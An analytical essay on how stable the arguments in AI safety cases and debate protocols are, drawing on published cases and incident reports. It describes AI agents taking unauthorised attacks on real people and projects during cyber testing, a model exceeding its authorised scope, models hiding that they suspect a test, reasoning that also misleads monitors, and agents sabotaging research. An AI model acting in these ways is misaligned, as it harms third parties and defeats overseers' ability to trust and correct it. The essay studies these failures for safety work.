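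A protocol could also aim for honesty, which is a weaker goal than correctness. UK AISI suggests trying to guarantee that a debate returns the model's best guess even when nobody can be certain of the answer. It tentatively defines honesty to mean that no small computation built from the model's own abilities can do much better than chance at telling correct runs from incorrect ones. UK AISI hopes that such a definition would allow weaker stability requirements, but nobody has yet shown how much weaker.

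## Are judgments about the safety of AI systems stable?

AI developers have begun to defend their safety judgments with safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write them, and several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for more capable models. A safety case resembles a decomposition, because its writer breaks the main claim into subclaims until each rests on evidence. The writer should also answer defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they proved right.

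Most of these arguments support one of three judgments: that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or that it does not pursue aims of its own. Judgments about capabilities and aims usually depend on many conditions all holding, so ρ grows with the number of conditions. Judgments about safeguards can have a ρ close to 1, because several safeguards would have to fail together for the model to do harm.

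### How sure must each part be?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined one claim from a safety case about cyberattacks, that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven parts all holding: three judgments about evidence, and four statements that the evidence or subclaims were enough to support the next step up in the argument. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely difficult, and the whole case has many more parts.

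Barrett and colleagues calculated the figure in two ways. The first multiplies the probabilities that each part is right, which assumes that the parts are independent. The second adds up the probabilities that each part is wrong, and is the bound Suppes proved for valid arguments, with ρ = 7. This sum is exact when no two parts can be wrong together, which is the pattern Bob creates when he spreads the blame. The paper mistakenly gives the condition as independence of the errors.

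They proposed asking a panel of language models for the probabilities instead of human experts. They found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought the attempt improved the safety case. They also suggested that a structure with several separate arguments for the same claim might help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise recommends combining alternative arguments, so that the conclusion relies on fewer assumptions.

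How much a second argument helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two arguments have seven parts each and either argument is enough. If each part has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, each argument fails 6.8% of the time and both fail about 0.5% of the time. But ρ is still 7, because Bob can pair each part of the first argument with a part of the second and say that exactly one pair is wrong. A second argument lowers ρ only if it is more stable than the first. One with three necessary parts, for example, would lower ρ to 3.

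### Does the model lack a dangerous capability?

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The argument was that such harm requires both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of these. The conclusion therefore holds if

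(harm requires stealth AND the model lacks it) OR (harm requires situational awareness AND the model lacks it).

If all four parts are true, ρ is 2 and no single error can overturn the conclusion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case for about a day a week over three months. They doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after running bad code for 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. If harm doesn't require stealth, the conclusion depends on situational awareness alone, so a single error is now enough to overturn it, even though ρ is still 2.

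The reviewers also found that DeepMind's sources did not establish basic situational awareness as the right minimum. A small ρ therefore gives little assurance here, because the parts of the argument are doubtful. The reviewers listed the use of "or" among the argument's departures from standard safety-case notation, although the "or" gives the conclusion a second route, which protects it from a single error.

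To claim that a model lacks an ability, testers must also have looked for it properly. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, show how much the setup can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. In a second setup, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

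Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special setup. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

Playing these games is not a dangerous capability, but tests of a dangerous capability could vary with the setup in the same way. Suppose a developer had to judge whether GPT-6 Astra's ability was below 80%. All six standard results would suggest that it was, but they would be misleading, because the model has the ability if any realistic setup brings it out. According to ARC Prize, one setup shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with its maker's own tools. A safety judgment usually requires the second.

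The claim that a system has a capability is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it lacks it. One verified success shows that the capability exists, so ρ = 1. If ten setups might reveal the capability and none does, the claim that it is absent has ρ = 10, and there may be other setups that nobody has thought of yet.

Developers have responded by acting before they can show that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. It had not determined that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule out a dangerous level of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could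 help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google DeepMind instead leaves a margin by setting alert levels below its thresholds. It assumes that a model under the alert level will stay under the threshold until the next round of tests. The outside reviewers pointed out that developers are meanwhile working to improve situational awareness, because it makes products more useful. They wanted the safety case to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

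### Would the safeguards stop it?

Suppose a developer relies on a filter, a monitor, a human reviewer and an isolated computer, any one of which would prevent a certain kind of harm. The rule is that at least one must work, so ρ is 1 if all four work.

This stability is harder to keep when there are several kinds of harm. If there are three, each with its own four safeguards, at least one safeguard must work for each kind, and ρ is 3. The claim that nobody has overlooked a fourth kind raises ρ to 4. This claim is the hardest to support, since the evidence for it is mostly that experts have looked for a fourth kind and haven't found one.

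Safeguards can be missing when they are needed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute used to test AI agents' cyber skills under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Under these conditions, safety depended heavily on the models' own restraint. In July 2026, some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs.

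The remaining layers can also share a weakness. In the worst run, Mythos 5 reasoned on poor grounds that its target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. If a safety case counts the model's restraint and monitoring as separate safeguards, it needs a subclaim that the same bad reasoning cannot defeat both.

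### Does it pursue aims of its own?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from UK AISI, gives the most detailed argument for this judgment, and it uses debate itself. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in an offline datacentre and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate, continues training it while it works, and has a separate checker debate each paper several times.

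The sketch has four key claims, all of which must hold. The table counts the smallest parts beneath each one.

| Key claim | What has to hold beneath it | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Suitable models exist; training has settled; it could feasibly find the best strategies; deliberately avoiding them is the main way it could fail; this has not happened | 5 |
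| Playing well means being right most of the time | Debate approximates a full argument tree; such trees lead to the truth; human judgments are good; simulated judgments match them; small errors don't change the answer; there are no other problems | 6 |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training works as planned | 1 |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Sabotage takes many bad actions; the agent can't take that many; the agent can't spread harmful code; it can't escape; there are no other threats | 5 |

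If all 17 parts are true, ρ is 17. If each part has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has up to a 17% chance of being wrong. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.7% confidence in each part. A separate copy of the model answers the developers' questions and needs its own similar argument.

A ρ of 17 is manageable for a debate about this list. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, 50 debates would give a 95% chance of catching a false claim at that value, compared with 11 debates if ρ were 4. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem. Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes blank, including the one for stability, and wrote that nobody could yet make a strong alignment argument on this basis.

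The fourth key claim shows how careful design can make a system safer even if the system makes mistakes. Suppose the agent takes N actions between resets, all of them good, and a disaster would require at least Z bad ones. By the formula for counting rules, the claim that there will be no disaster has ρ = N/Z. With N = 10,000 and Z = 100, ρ is 100. If 0.1% of actions are bad and errors are independent, the agent takes about ten bad actions per run and practically never reaches 100. But with the same average error rate, it could also behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take 100 bad actions in the tenth, so that one run in ten would end in disaster.

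A model with aims of its own has a reason to save its bad actions for the runs where they matter, so the second pattern is the one to worry about. Buhl and colleagues make a similarly pessimistic assumption, that the agent uses its errors to do as much harm as it can. Their argument works only when a disaster requires many bad actions. If one bad action is enough, Z is 1 and ρ is 10,000.

Resets, isolation and repeated checks have to be part of the design from the start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for mostly justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in other fields use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

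Developers' published assessments rest on several kinds of evidence, which should help if they are independent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and abilities the model would need for hidden wrongdoing, such as keeping secrets. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic wrote that the final model was much improved, but that reckless and deceptive actions did not seem to have disappeared entirely. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting agents built on the model work more widely inside the company.

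Behavioural tests all assume that the model would act the same way if it did not suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Researchers found this only by examining the model's internal workings.

Test results can also be uninformative simply because a model refuses the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. But two of the models often refused the tasks, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model would do the work honestly.

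### Replaying the July 2026 incident

UK AISI's follow-up to the incident, summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), shows which changes to a test alter a model's behaviour. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its earlier progress. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no harm.

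After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. Only an explicit instruction not to attack made a large difference, and even with that instruction the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

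A judge who had only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would have concluded that the model was safe. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. All the bad reasons Mythos 5 gave about whether the maintainer was real supported the conclusion that he or she was not, so a majority vote over the model's reasons would not have corrected the mistake.

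Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step. In the last column, the label on each run is a subclaim, and the question is whether at least 1% of runs ended in an attempt. The 1% threshold is illustrative.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | At least 1%? | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
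| Mythos 5 | 60% | yes | 1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | yes | 1.03 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | yes | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | yes | 1.17 |
| Opus 5 | 1% | too close to tell | very large |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | no | 142 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | no | 100 |

The verdict that Mythos 5 is dangerous in these scenarios is extremely stable, because it would be wrong only if nearly all the runs labelled as attacks were mislabelled. The verdict that Opus 5.5 attacks in less than 1% of runs is fragile. If the researchers had missed an attack in one run in 100, it would be wrong.

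The two models at 0% also gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. However, recent Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

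Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's own test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's scenarios, however, Astra attempted attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Astra stated in 89% of those runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

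### Reasons for and against expecting stable safety judgments

A major reason for optimism is that developers can choose what they have to defend. They can add safeguards, limit how much damage one action can do, and stay well clear of a threshold. Safety judgments also draw on many kinds of evidence, as do judgments in the empirical fields where Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant. When a model is clearly dangerous, a few good demonstrations can make the argument that it is dangerous very stable.

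On the other hand, safety claims are mostly claims that something never or hardly ever happens. If a developer supports such a claim by counting good outcomes, and allows harmful outcomes in at most a share τ of cases, ρ is at least about 1/τ, even if no harmful outcome occurs. A stricter safety standard therefore makes the argument more fragile. This lower bound on ρ is about 100 for a limit of 1%, and about a million for a limit of one in a million.

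Layered safeguards seem to avoid this. If three layers each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But stability alone guarantees only that they fail together at most one time in 100. The lower figure depends on independence, which is hard to assume when a capable model is looking for a way past all three.

The arguments above suggest that findings of danger tend to be stable when they rest on demonstrations, as do claims that a particular harm would have to get past several safeguards. Claims that a capability is absent, that a list of threats is complete, or that good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere tend to be unstable. A complete safety case usually needs both kinds of claim, so its ρ depends largely on its least stable parts. These are estimates from a handful of published arguments, and nobody has measured ρ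 across a representative set of real safety decisions.

### What happens when an argument fails the check?

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that their protocol errs on the side of safety, because it rejects a dishonest prover's unstable argument. Buhl and colleagues similarly wrote that unstable questions would get no answer, which makes the protocol safe for every question but useful only for stable ones. This is reasonable if Alice is arguing that a system is safe to deploy and the developer will hold the system back unless she wins.

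If Alice argues that a system already in use is dangerous and the developer should stop it, rejecting her argument leaves the system running. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the same errors overturn a claim and its denial, so both have the same ρ. The important choice is which action the developer takes when neither side has a stable argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI decided in advance that, in their 2025 decisions on weapons risks, they would require protections unless they could rule out the danger, so nobody had to prove that the danger was real. A debate could work the same way by placing the burden of proof only on the side arguing that a system is safe. The other side would then not need a stable argument of its own.

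Many safe systems would also fail under such a limit. With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice would lose the 17-part case even if every part were true. A developer facing competition might soon abandon such a rule. It would be better to allow a larger ρ and run the extra debates, as long as only one or two levels are that sensitive.

Someone warning of a disaster can also defend the weaker claim that it is likely enough to justify a pause. If the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as a pause, a pause that would prevent it is worthwhile whenever the disaster's probability is above 1%. An estimate can exceed that threshold by a wide margin. Carlsmith's six premises, for instance, give a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. Lowering the probability of each premise by ten percentage points still gives 1.6%, so the claim that the risk is above 1% holds even when the estimate falls by more than two thirds.

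A correct warning with an unstable argument may get Alice almost no reward in prover-estimator debate, and it loses in Li and colleagues' protocol. A system trained with either protocol could learn to keep quiet about dangers it suspects but can't support with a stable argument. Developers could avoid this by collecting such warnings outside the debate and treating them as reasons to investigate.

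Holding back a new system is not always the cautious choice either. Suppose a company uses Mythos 5 for security work and is considering a switch to Opus 5.5. The argument that Opus 5.5 is safe assumes that its good behaviour was not a response to being tested, which nobody has established. If the company rejects that argument, it keeps using Mythos 5, which attempted an attack in 60% of the simulated runs.
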